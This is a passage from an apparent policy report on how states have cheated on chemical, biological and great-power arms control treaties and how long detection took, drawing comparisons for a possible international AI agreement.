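On 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, which was also the last remaining weapon that any party had declared by then. The OPCW (2023) reported that 72,304 metric tonnes had been destroyed since 1997. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) reports that Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria held the small remainder. South Korea declared its stockpile on condition of anonymity, so official documents refer to it only as "a State Party".

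Russia and the United States, the two largest possessors, both finished destroying their chemical weapons late. The convention gave them ten years, with a possible extension of five, so the final deadline was April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States almost six years later. Uzumcu (2024), who ran the OPCW at the time of the deadline, recalls that there was no legal basis for extending it again. After long and sometimes fierce debates, the parties agreed that the major possessors could continue destroying their stockpiles under some additional transparency measures.

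Destroying the weapons is the convention's central duty, so missing the deadline by years was more serious than filing a late report. It was still a technical breach, because both countries had declared these weapons, kept destroying them and let inspectors watch. Part of the American delay came from local opposition to incineration, which led the army to adopt a different method in Kentucky. A government could in theory delay destruction to keep an arsenal in reserve, but inspectors would have seen any attempt to take weapons out of storage. The main harm was probably political. American officials worried that Iran, Syria and Russia would cite the delays as proof of hypocrisy.

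Albania also committed a technical breach. Some years after joining, it found a small stockpile left by its former communist rulers. It declared the weapons in 2003 and had destroyed them by 2007.

### Syria

In August 2013 rockets carrying nerve agent struck Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff 2026) puts the death toll at roughly 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention on 14 September and became bound by it a month later. The attack therefore does not count as a defection from the convention, although it was a war crime.

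Syria's disarmament went well at first. In 2014, while the country was at war, ships carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

The attacks continued during and after the removal. In August 2016 a joint panel of the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for an April 2014 chlorine attack on the town of Talmenes. The panel later blamed Syria for an April 2017 nerve-agent attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in November 2017.

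In June 2018 the parties responded by giving the OPCW's staff the job of identifying attackers. Two years later the new team held Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in March 2017 on another town, Ltamenah. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a party with using chemical weapons. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks. Syria did none of what the Council asked, and in April 2021 the parties suspended several of its rights, including its vote. Bashar al-Assad's government always denied using chemical weapons, and Russia defended it.

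Meanwhile, inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration. They have raised 26 issues since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026. Some of the remaining 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. A United Nations official told the Security Council in 2023 that more than two and a half years had passed between rounds of talks. The inspectors had good reason to think that Syria was hiding something, but they could not find it without Syria's help.

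That help came only after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government took inspectors to undeclared sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* puts the number at more than 70 and says searchers also found ingredients for nerve agent. *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the bombs were the same type Syrian forces had used at Ltamenah in March 2017. Russia's delegate complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, but the match makes the earlier findings against Syria harder to dismiss as politics.

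The full extent of the programme is still unknown. Assad's government declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and had found traces of chemical agent in buried barrels. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them to the OPCW.

In June 2026 Syria added another production facility, a newly discovered nerve-agent ingredient, empty munitions and two storage sites to its declaration, according to *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all empty. These were the first declared Syrian chemical weapons whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports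 that in early November an OPCW team identified equipment that it believes Assad's programme used to make or deliver chemical weapons. On 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

Syria's detection lag depends on which offence one measures.

| What Syria did | When | Official discovery | Lag |
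|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine attack on Talmenes | April 2014 | August 2016, UN and OPCW panel | 2 years 4 months |
| Attacks on Ltamenah | March 2017 | April 2020, OPCW team | 3 years |
| Kept undeclared munitions | from October 2013 | May 2026, OPCW inspectors | 12 years 7 months |

The lags for the attacks end at the official finding of blame, but news of the attacks spread within hours because they left victims and witnesses. A hidden stockpile leaves neither, so finding one took far longer. Secretly training a forbidden AI system would be more like keeping a hidden stockpile than mounting an attack.

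The parties knew that Syria was cheating long before they found the bombs. If the question is only whether Syria defected, the lag was about three years, from October 2013 to the panel's finding in 2016. The lag of more than 12 years is the relevant one for a government that wants to know what weapons it might face.

In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although the OPCW had reported six weeks earlier that Syria had not completed any of the measures the Council demanded in 2020. The parties had made this possible in November 2025 by letting the Council consider partial progress, and the Council cited a "significant change in circumstances", as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. As with Syria's secret reactor, the parties treated the country most leniently when the proof against it was strongest.

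### Libya

Libya joined the convention in early 2004, soon after it agreed to give up its nuclear programme. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and thousands of empty bombs, which it quickly crushed while inspectors watched. For the next seven years it looked like a model of voluntary disarmament, apart from repeated delays in destroying the agent.

After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities reported chemical munitions that the old government had never declared, including several hundred artillery shells. OPCW inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. Libya had hidden these weapons for nearly eight years while it cooperated with inspectors on the rest of its stockpile.

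Libya more likely hid the shells deliberately than lost track of them. Albania's government did lose track of old chemical weapons, but it had inherited them from a fallen regime, whereas Gaddafi's own government had acquired the shells. The hidden stock was small compared with what Libya had declared, and there is no evidence that Gaddafi used it.

### Russia

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Both survived. In July the same nerve agent killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman whose partner had found the discarded container. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not say who had used it. The UK government's *Statement to the 109th session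 of the Executive Council of the OPCW* blames Russia for Sturgess's death. Russia denies any involvement.

In August 2020 a nerve agent from the same family nearly killed Alexei Navalny, the leading Russian opposition politician. German laboratories identified it and the OPCW confirmed their result. The next year 45 states formally questioned Russia about the poisoning. According to a British statement in The Trench's *OPCW*, Russia attacked those states and the OPCW's staff instead of answering. Russia denies poisoning Navalny too.

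The remaining accusations concern the war in Ukraine. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used a choking agent and riot-control agents against Ukrainian soldiers. German and Dutch intelligence services accused Russia of the same in July 2025, and Britain supported the accusation. The OPCW has found a riot-control agent in samples from the front line, but has not said which side released it. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

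The OPCW has not made a formal finding against Russia in any of these cases, so Russia counts as a disputed case. Still, the Salisbury poisoning is hard to explain unless Russia was responsible. Soviet scientists developed the agent, very few laboratories could make it, and Russia had an obvious motive for killing Skripal. The evidence about Ukraine is weaker because much of it comes from Ukraine and its allies, and the public cannot examine the intelligence.

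If Russia carried out either poisoning, it defected, even if two poisonings seem too small to defeat the purpose of a treaty about weapons of mass destruction. The convention bans any use of chemical weapons, and a state that can poison people with a rare nerve agent must have made it or kept it somewhere that inspectors have never seen. Nobody outside Russia can say when the defection began, so the case has no usable detection lag. If Russia never gave up the capability, it had hidden it for about 20 years by the time of the Salisbury attack.

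### Iran, Myanmar and Sudan

The United States has also accused several states that never declared a stockpile of violating the convention. It says that some of the munitions found in Libya after 2011 came from Iran in the 1980s, and that Iran failed to declare the transfer. Iran, whose soldiers and civilians suffered heavily from Iraqi chemical attacks in that decade, denies violating the convention. American officials said that Myanmar had failed to declare a chemical weapons programme from the 1980s and might still have remnants of it. Myanmar denies having chemical weapons. In 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during the country's civil war, which the government denies.

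These cases are weaker than those against Syria and Libya, because they rest mainly on American intelligence and no OPCW finding supports them. The United States could have asked for a challenge inspection in any of the three countries. It did not, perhaps because asking would have been politically damaging, and outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging the claims.

### The defection rate

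The convention had 193 parties in 2023. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside it.

| Who counts as a cheat | Share of all 193 parties | Share of the eight that declared stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| Libya and Syria | 2 (1.0%) | 2 (25%) |
| The same, plus Russia | 3 (1.6%) | 3 (38%) |
| The same, plus Iran, Myanmar and Sudan | 6 (3.1%) | 3 (38%) |

The best single estimate of the violation rate among the stockpile states is 38 percent. This counts Russia as a violator, because the evidence from Salisbury is too strong to leave it out. An analyst who accepts only official OPCW findings and the new governments' own admissions would exclude Russia and use 25 percent. Because there are only eight stockpile states, each case moves the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

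The list of eight is also an imperfect measure of capability, because it relies on states' own declarations. It would omit a party that hid its entire stockpile, and it omits countries such as Britain and France, which made chemical weapons in the past but had none left to declare. Fourteen parties declared former production facilities, including Iran and seven of the eight stockpile states. Adding Albania, the eighth, gives 15 states with some history of making or holding the weapons. Libya and Syria are 13 percent of that group. The share rises to 20 percent if Russia is included, and to 27 percent if Iran is as well.

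How states joined may matter as much as their capabilities. Syria joined under threat of attack, and Libya after years of sanctions and secret negotiations with Washington and London. Both had reason to give up just enough to relieve the pressure. India and South Korea, which declared their stockpiles under no such threat, destroyed them without any known cheating. Russia does not fit this pattern, because it helped negotiate the convention and joined without coercion.

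Russia, Libya and Syria all cheated, but they gave up the weapons they had originally declared, which in Russia's case meant destroying some 40,000 tonnes. The amounts Libya and Syria are known to have held back are small by comparison. Even a party that cheated could therefore end up with far fewer weapons than it would have had without the convention. But this did not stop Syria's government from continuing to kill people with chlorine, which it could obtain legally.

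## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, 22 years before the ban on chemical weapons, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's official documents and record who has joined. The Soviet Union also ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for the convention's first 17 years. Iraq and South Africa cheated too, on a much smaller scale.

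### A ban without inspectors

Parties promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. They must destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. Like the ban on chemical weapons, this ban depends on purpose, because the same laboratory can work on a vaccine or a weapon. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) counts 189 parties. The U.S. State Department counted 186 at the end of 2024, partly because it does not recognise the Palestinians' accession.

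The negotiators deliberately left out inspections. The Soviet Union would not accept them, and Western governments did not insist. President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, after concluding that germ weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons. A rival's cheating therefore did not seem to matter much. That view was reasonable for the weapons of the 1960s, but it became much harder to defend once scientists learned to alter genes.

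A party that suspects another of a violation can call for consultations. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of releasing a crop pest over the island, and Russia did so in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting resolved the dispute. Russia also complained to the Security Council about the laboratories in 2022, the only time any party has made such a complaint. The Council rejected the investigation Russia wanted by three votes to two, with ten abstentions. The rejection did little harm because the charge was baseless, but the Soviet Union held a veto on the Council for all the years it was cheating, so a complaint against it would have failed.

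The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not their secret production. Even this limited power has opponents. Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of it in October 2026, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories and, in later versions, their past weapons programmes. The commitment to file is politically but not legally binding, and for decades most parties ignored it. The number of declarations filed in a year first passed 100 in 2023. CBW Events (2025), which covers the convention's meetings, reported 117 for 2025, the sixth yearly record in a row, but more than a third of the parties still filed nothing.

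Filing declarations is weak evidence of compliance because nobody checks them. The Soviet Union filed them while its programme was running. China has filed every year since 1989 and has never mentioned the offensive programme that the United States believes it once had.

### The failed protocol

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to add inspections. It would have required states to declare their most relevant sites, accept visits to them, and submit to short-notice investigations if another party suspected a breach. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. In July the United States rejected it and said no redrafting would help.

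American officials argued that inspectors would catch few cheats, because a weapons programme can hide in a small building and looks much like legitimate research. They also thought that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of military biodefence work, and that the draft protocol would weaken export controls. Supporters replied that inspections can deter cheating even if they are not certain to catch it. A weapons programme can also be large, and the Soviet one had dozens of sites.

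The American objection about detection was serious, but it was probably not the only reason for the rejection. That September, reporters revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, some of which critics thought came close to the convention's limits. The United States therefore had its own reasons to dislike on-site visits. Iran, China and Russia had also made the negotiations harder, though all three were still taking part when the United States withdrew from the talks. Iran and China wanted the protocol to loosen export controls, and Russia wanted numerical limits, from which a cheat might have learned how much it could safely keep.

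The parties did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022. The working group they set up that year is due to hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. By late August it had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but Iran and Russia had raised objections and the American delegation had questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. The long-running dispute over exports also remained unresolved. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states want easier access to materials and expertise, while others want to keep their right to refuse such transfers.

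Even a successful session would not produce inspectors soon. CBW Events (2026) reports that the parties broadly agree that their 2027 review conference should create another working group, this one on compliance and verification. The review conference after that is due in 2032.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that Moscow decided to build a much larger programme, based on new genetic techniques, at about the time that Nixon closed the American one. The Soviet government signed the convention in April 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business.

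The Soviet army ran five sites. Nearly 50 more institutes and plants worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Estimates of the programme's peak staff run to about 60,000. Even with so many people involved, Western governments did not learn the programme's full extent until the convention had been in force for nearly 15 years.

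Part of the Soviet motive was a mistaken belief that the United States was still making germ weapons in secret. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former leaders of the Soviet programme for a history of it, found that officials held this belief and that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Americans had stopped, but the convention gave them no way to prove it. Inspections might have reassured Moscow, although a government that suspicious could easily have decided that the Americans were keeping inspectors away from the real weapons sites. Rivals under an unverified AI agreement could make the same mistake about each other.

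In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The United States raised the outbreak publicly in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva. Soviet officials kept to their explanation, and in 1988 the government sent medical officials to America to present it. Some respected Western scientists found it plausible because livestock in the region sometimes caught anthrax.

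The Soviet claim that meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak was discredited soon after the Soviet Union dissolved. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, told a newspaper that the military was responsible. Two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples from the KGB. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat explanation credible, visited in 1992 and 1993 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

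Few violations will leave evidence as strong as dozens of deaths near a military laboratory. Even so, establishing the cause of those deaths took 13 years because outsiders had no right to inspect the site.

The United States formally accused the Soviet Union in January 1984 of running an offensive programme, and the accusation was correct. The same finding, which New Paradigms Forum quotes, also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in the "production, transfer and use of toxins". This second accusation was based partly on yellow spots that refugees from Southeast Asia had described as residue from chemical attacks. Meselson and other scientists argued that the spots were bee droppings, and most independent experts came to agree. The United States never withdrew the toxin accusation, which made the correct one easier to dismiss.

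Two defectors supplied evidence of the Soviet programme that satellites and spies had missed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders in private, partly to avoid endangering Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms or other arms talks. The Soviet government let American and British experts visit four sites in January 1991 but continued to deny the programme. On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin confirmed that it had existed and ordered an end to it.

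| Step in the discovery | Date | Years since the convention took effect |
|---|---|---|
| First public American accusation, over Sverdlovsk | March 1980 | 5 |
| Formal American finding of an offensive programme | January 1984 | 9 |
| First senior defector | October 1989 | 15 |
| Russian admission | April 1992 | 17 |

Some histories say that the Soviet Union cheated for two decades, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says more than fifteen years. The figures differ mostly because they start from different dates. A state that has signed a treaty but is not yet bound by it must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but does not have to follow its detailed terms. The Soviet Union therefore began breaking the convention in 1975, when it became bound by it, although it had been acting in bad faith since at least 1972, when it signed.

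Nobody outside Russia knows how much of the Soviet programme survived. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to one another's sites. Experts visited several civilian sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s over access to the Russian military laboratories, which are still closed to outsiders. Russia has since made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

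### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq and South Africa both signed the convention in 1972. South Africa became a full party in 1975, but Iraq did so only in June 1991, when the Security Council required it to join after the Gulf War. The same kind of secret work between 1975 and June 1991 therefore counts differently for the two countries.

| State | Before signing | As a signatory | As a full party |
|---|---|---|---|
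| Soviet Union | Weapons work from the 1920s | Expanded the programme, 1972 to 1975 | Ran it in secret, 1975 to 1992 |
| Iraq | None known | Built weapons, mainly from 1985 to early 1991 | Hid the programme and kept a disguised factory, 1991 to 1996 |
| South Africa | None known | None known | Ran a secret programme from 1981 to the early 1990s |

**Iraq.** Iraq's worst conduct came before the convention fully bound it. Once it became a party, it had to destroy its weapons and convert or dismantle what it had used to make them. It apparently destroyed the weapons in the summer of 1991, but kept its main factory, passed it off as a civilian plant, and lied to UN inspectors. Hiding a working weapons factory defeats the convention's purpose, so Iraq counts as a defector.

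The inspectors, who worked alongside the IAEA's nuclear teams, had far more power than the rejected protocol would have given anyone. They could go almost anywhere in a defeated country under sanctions, but they still needed four years to get a confession. In July 1995, after they traced imports that Iraq could not explain, Iraq admitted making biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August. The inspectors demolished the factory in 1996.

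Defectors can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials relied heavily on an Iraqi exile code-named Curveball when they said that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories, but the laboratories did not exist.

South Africa's apartheid government began its weapons programme, Project Coast, in 1981 under an army doctor, Wouter Basson. It was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, and much of its biological work seems to have been meant to kill individual opponents rather than for use on the battlefield. The government wound it down in the early 1990s. American and British diplomats confronted South Africa about it in 1994. Most of the public learned of it in 1998, 17 years after it began, when the Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings on apartheid-era crimes. A court acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002.

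### Current American findings

The table sets the U.S. State Department's findings for 2024 beside the main evidence in the unclassified 2025 edition of its compliance report.

| State | Party since | Finding for 2024 | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1975 | Violation | Costly renovation of a military laboratory, military sites never declared, no proof that the Soviet programme ended |
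| North Korea | 1987 | Violation | Scientific and industrial capability, no declaration since 1990 |
| China | 1984 | Concern | Military research on toxins, no proof that it dismantled an earlier programme |
| Iran | 1973 | Concern | Research at institutes linked to the military, only two declarations since 2011, both incomplete |

The United States has changed its assessment of Russia more than once. In 2005 it judged that Russia still had an offensive programme. In 2010 it saw "no indications" that current Russian research broke the convention, though it could not tell whether Russia had disposed of what it inherited from the Soviet Union. In 2020 it again said only that it could not confirm that Russia had done so. It now states that Russia took over the Soviet programme, continued it and can produce and use biological weapons.

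The published evidence does not show which of these verdicts is right. An army that was secretly making weapons would renovate its old laboratory and keep foreigners out, but so might an army that was secretive about its defences. More suggestively, Zilinskas and Mauger (2018) report that Russia's defence minister told Vladimir Putin of plans for weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones, and that the government later deleted the remark from the public transcript. Zilinskas and Mauger still treat the existence of a Russian weapons programme as an open question. A presentation by the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the American National Defense University, noted that there was no public reporting of a large programme in any country.

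In 2021, Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the American compliance report for its "lack of any conclusive evidence", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. That is a fair description of the unclassified text, but the complaint is self-serving because Russia has refused for 30 years to open its military laboratories.

The United States says outright that North Korea has a national biological weapons programme, but it has not publicly identified a site, stockpile or test. The public evidence mostly shows that North Korea could make such weapons. American officials acknowledge that they find it hard to distinguish Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from prohibited work, and they do not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

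The grade for China is surprisingly mild. American officials believe that China, which joined the convention in 1984, had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s. If they are right, China broke the convention, even if it complies now. China has never acknowledged such a programme.

According to the Arms Control Association, the six countries that the United States accused in 2005 also included Cuba and Syria. Syria had signed the convention but not ratified it. Neither country appears in the 2025 edition's findings on the convention.

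### Two readings of the same record

By the widest published count, 23 states have had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme since 1915. In the table, the Soviet Union and Russia count as one party.

| Who counts as a cheat | Number | Share of 189 parties | Share of the 23 with a known or suspected programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa | 3 | 1.6% | 13% |
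| The same, plus North Korea | 4 | 2.1% | 17% |
| The same, plus China and Iran | 6 | 3.2% | 26% |

The shares in the last column are probably too low. Several of the 23 states, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, had ended their programmes before the convention took effect, and a few others never became full parties. The 13 percent figure is best read as a minimum, because it counts only cases that later governments, official inquiries or the states themselves confirmed.

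One can read this record as a success. Half a century ago many experts expected germ weapons to spread widely, but the weapons did not. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, credits the convention with a major part in this "underlying success". The convention may have worked by making the weapons disgraceful, so that even governments that wanted them had to keep their programmes secret and could not openly train armies to use them. It also helped that most generals had little desire for weapons that act slowly and may infect their own troops.

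The same figures are also consistent with a much worse record, because nobody was checking for violations. The number of active programmes may have peaked in 1990, possibly at eight, 15 years after the ban took effect. The count of three also gives the Soviet Union the same weight as South Africa, although the Soviet programme was bigger than all the others combined.

The way the three violations were exposed also suggests that others may have gone undetected. They came to light when the Soviet Union collapsed, South Africa replaced its system of government, and Iraq lost a war. China and North Korea have had no such upheaval since they joined the convention, and Iran has had none since its 1979 revolution, so any of them could have kept a more recent programme secret.

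However, opening up a closed state does not always reveal cheating. When Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes in 2003, American and British experts also looked for a biological programme and found no sign of an active one. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that it had restarted its biological programme after 1996. These cases make it less likely that every suspected state is guilty. They provide little evidence about great powers, which are the hardest to force to open up and would matter most in an AI agreement. The Soviet Union is the only great power whose biological programme outsiders have seen from the inside while it was bound by the convention.

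## Arms limits between rival great powers

Arms limits between rival great powers have only a few parties, unlike the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. Each party could build what the agreement restricts, and each regards another party as its main rival. A US–China agreement on AI would be similar, so these treaties are its closest precedents, though there are only a handful of them.

Arms limits between rival great powers also work differently from the global treaties. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain that the American and Soviet treaties created no agency to collect data or judge disputes. Each side watched the other with satellites and, later, inspectors, and decided for itself whether the other was complying. A joint commission discussed complaints.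 If it could not settle one, the injured side could tolerate the breach, retaliate or leave the treaty.

China has never joined any of the agreements described below. They show how the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have behaved under limits, but they can only suggest how China might behave.

### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy wanted to avoid an expensive race to build warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size and total tonnage of their largest ships, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller ones. Japan's allowance was lower than the American and British ones.

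No inspectors checked the ships. Each government announced its ships' weights, and the others could only trust those figures or make their own estimates from a distance. Italy and Japan both built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit. According to a Hoover Institution essay, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union all bent or broke the limits agreed in 1930 or 1936.

Germany is the best-documented case of cheating, having broken the limits it accepted in the Treaty of Versailles and in a later naval agreement with Britain. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship weighed 41,700. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper*, officially 10,000 tons, weighed 14,475. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, accuses Germany of breaking the Washington agreements, but Germany never joined them.

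Outsiders could easily count battleships but could not weigh them. A British naval planner who had helped negotiate the agreement with Germany wrote that the main safeguard against cheating on weight was "the good faith of the signatories". The British navy rejected its own intelligence service's estimates of the *Bismarck*. It accepted the ship's true weight about six years after construction began, when it had already sunk the ship.

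Japan's departure did more damage than the overweight ships. Japan had long resented its lower allowance, and it walked out of the conference to renew the treaties, which then lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old weight limit. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, still credit the treaties with 14 years of restraint.

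### SALT

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, in 1969. Their first agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, froze the construction of launchers for intercontinental missiles and allowed new submarine launchers only as replacements for older ones. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement expired in 1977.

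SALT II, signed in 1979, set broader limits on missiles and bombers. The US Senate never approved it, so it never took effect, but both governments said they would respect it. In 1982 Reagan promised to observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. His administration accused Moscow of breaking the treaty in 1984, and in May 1986 he dropped his promise, on the advice of the Defense Department and against that of the State Department. He said the United States would still not deploy more long-range launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union had. Since SALT II never bound either country, Soviet breaches were broken political promises, not defections.

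The first SALT agreement has a clean record, but that record is weak evidence of self-restraint. Podvig and Woolf note that some of these treaties mostly confirmed the forces each side would probably have built anyway. A government gains little by breaking such a limit.

### The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. Its American supporters reasoned that neither side would need to keep adding missiles if the other could not shield its whole territory. The treaty let each side defend two sites, which a 1974 amendment cut to one. The United States' only site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and Congress voted the next day to close it.

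The treaty also required each side to put any new early-warning radar on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors over a wide area. Soviet radars of this kind took five to seven years to build, so an illegal one would give the Americans years of warning that a nationwide defence might be coming.

In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. Moscow had reportedly decided to build it in 1979, and analysts think work began in 1981 or 1982. One of its two buildings eventually stood 270 feet tall, yet American satellites missed it for a year or more, perhaps because nobody had a reason to look there. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and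 Guthe, 2018) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

Former Soviet officials say that the Krasnoyarsk radar was meant to close a gap in their early-warning network. A legal site existed at Norilsk, in the far north, but building on permafrost would have been slow and expensive. The officials knew that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty and expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality. Some American defence officials suspected a worse motive and thought the site was ideal for directing a nationwide missile defence. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, which fits the Soviet account better.

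The Soviet government at first said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Three members of Congress visited in 1987 and found it poorly suited both to that job and to directing interceptors. Soviet representatives eventually conceded in the treaty's joint commission that it was poorly suited to tracking objects in space.

The Soviet Union in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty by building new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. The United States answered that it was modernizing old radars that the treaty permitted. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, but it never gained much support.

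Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, spent four years looking for a compromise. His government offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped at Thule and Fylingdales. It then offered to remove the equipment if the United States promised not to leave the ABM Treaty, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted that nothing but the foundations could remain. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar a clear violation of the treaty. Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth, which is hard to believe, since in 1987 he had signed a memorandum on how to handle the American accusation.

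Koch and colleagues credit American persistence as well as Gorbachev's wish for better relations. Dodge, writing for the same institute eight years later, thinks American pressure had little to do with it and political change in Moscow was decisive. The pressure was certainly less firm than it sounded. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but that December he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. American officials did warn, however, that the Senate might not approve the next treaty, START, while the dispute continued, and Gorbachev badly wanted START. Both explanations are probably right, because the threat to withhold a treaty would have had little effect on a leader who didn't want more of them.

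The ABM Treaty lasted another dozen years. The United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw, and did so in 2002. It left because it wanted defences against missiles from North Korea and Iran, which had never signed the treaty. It did not accuse Russia of any new breach.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed about 800 missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,800. Inspectors visited bases and factories until the treaty's inspection period ended on 31 May 2001. After that, each country had only its own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

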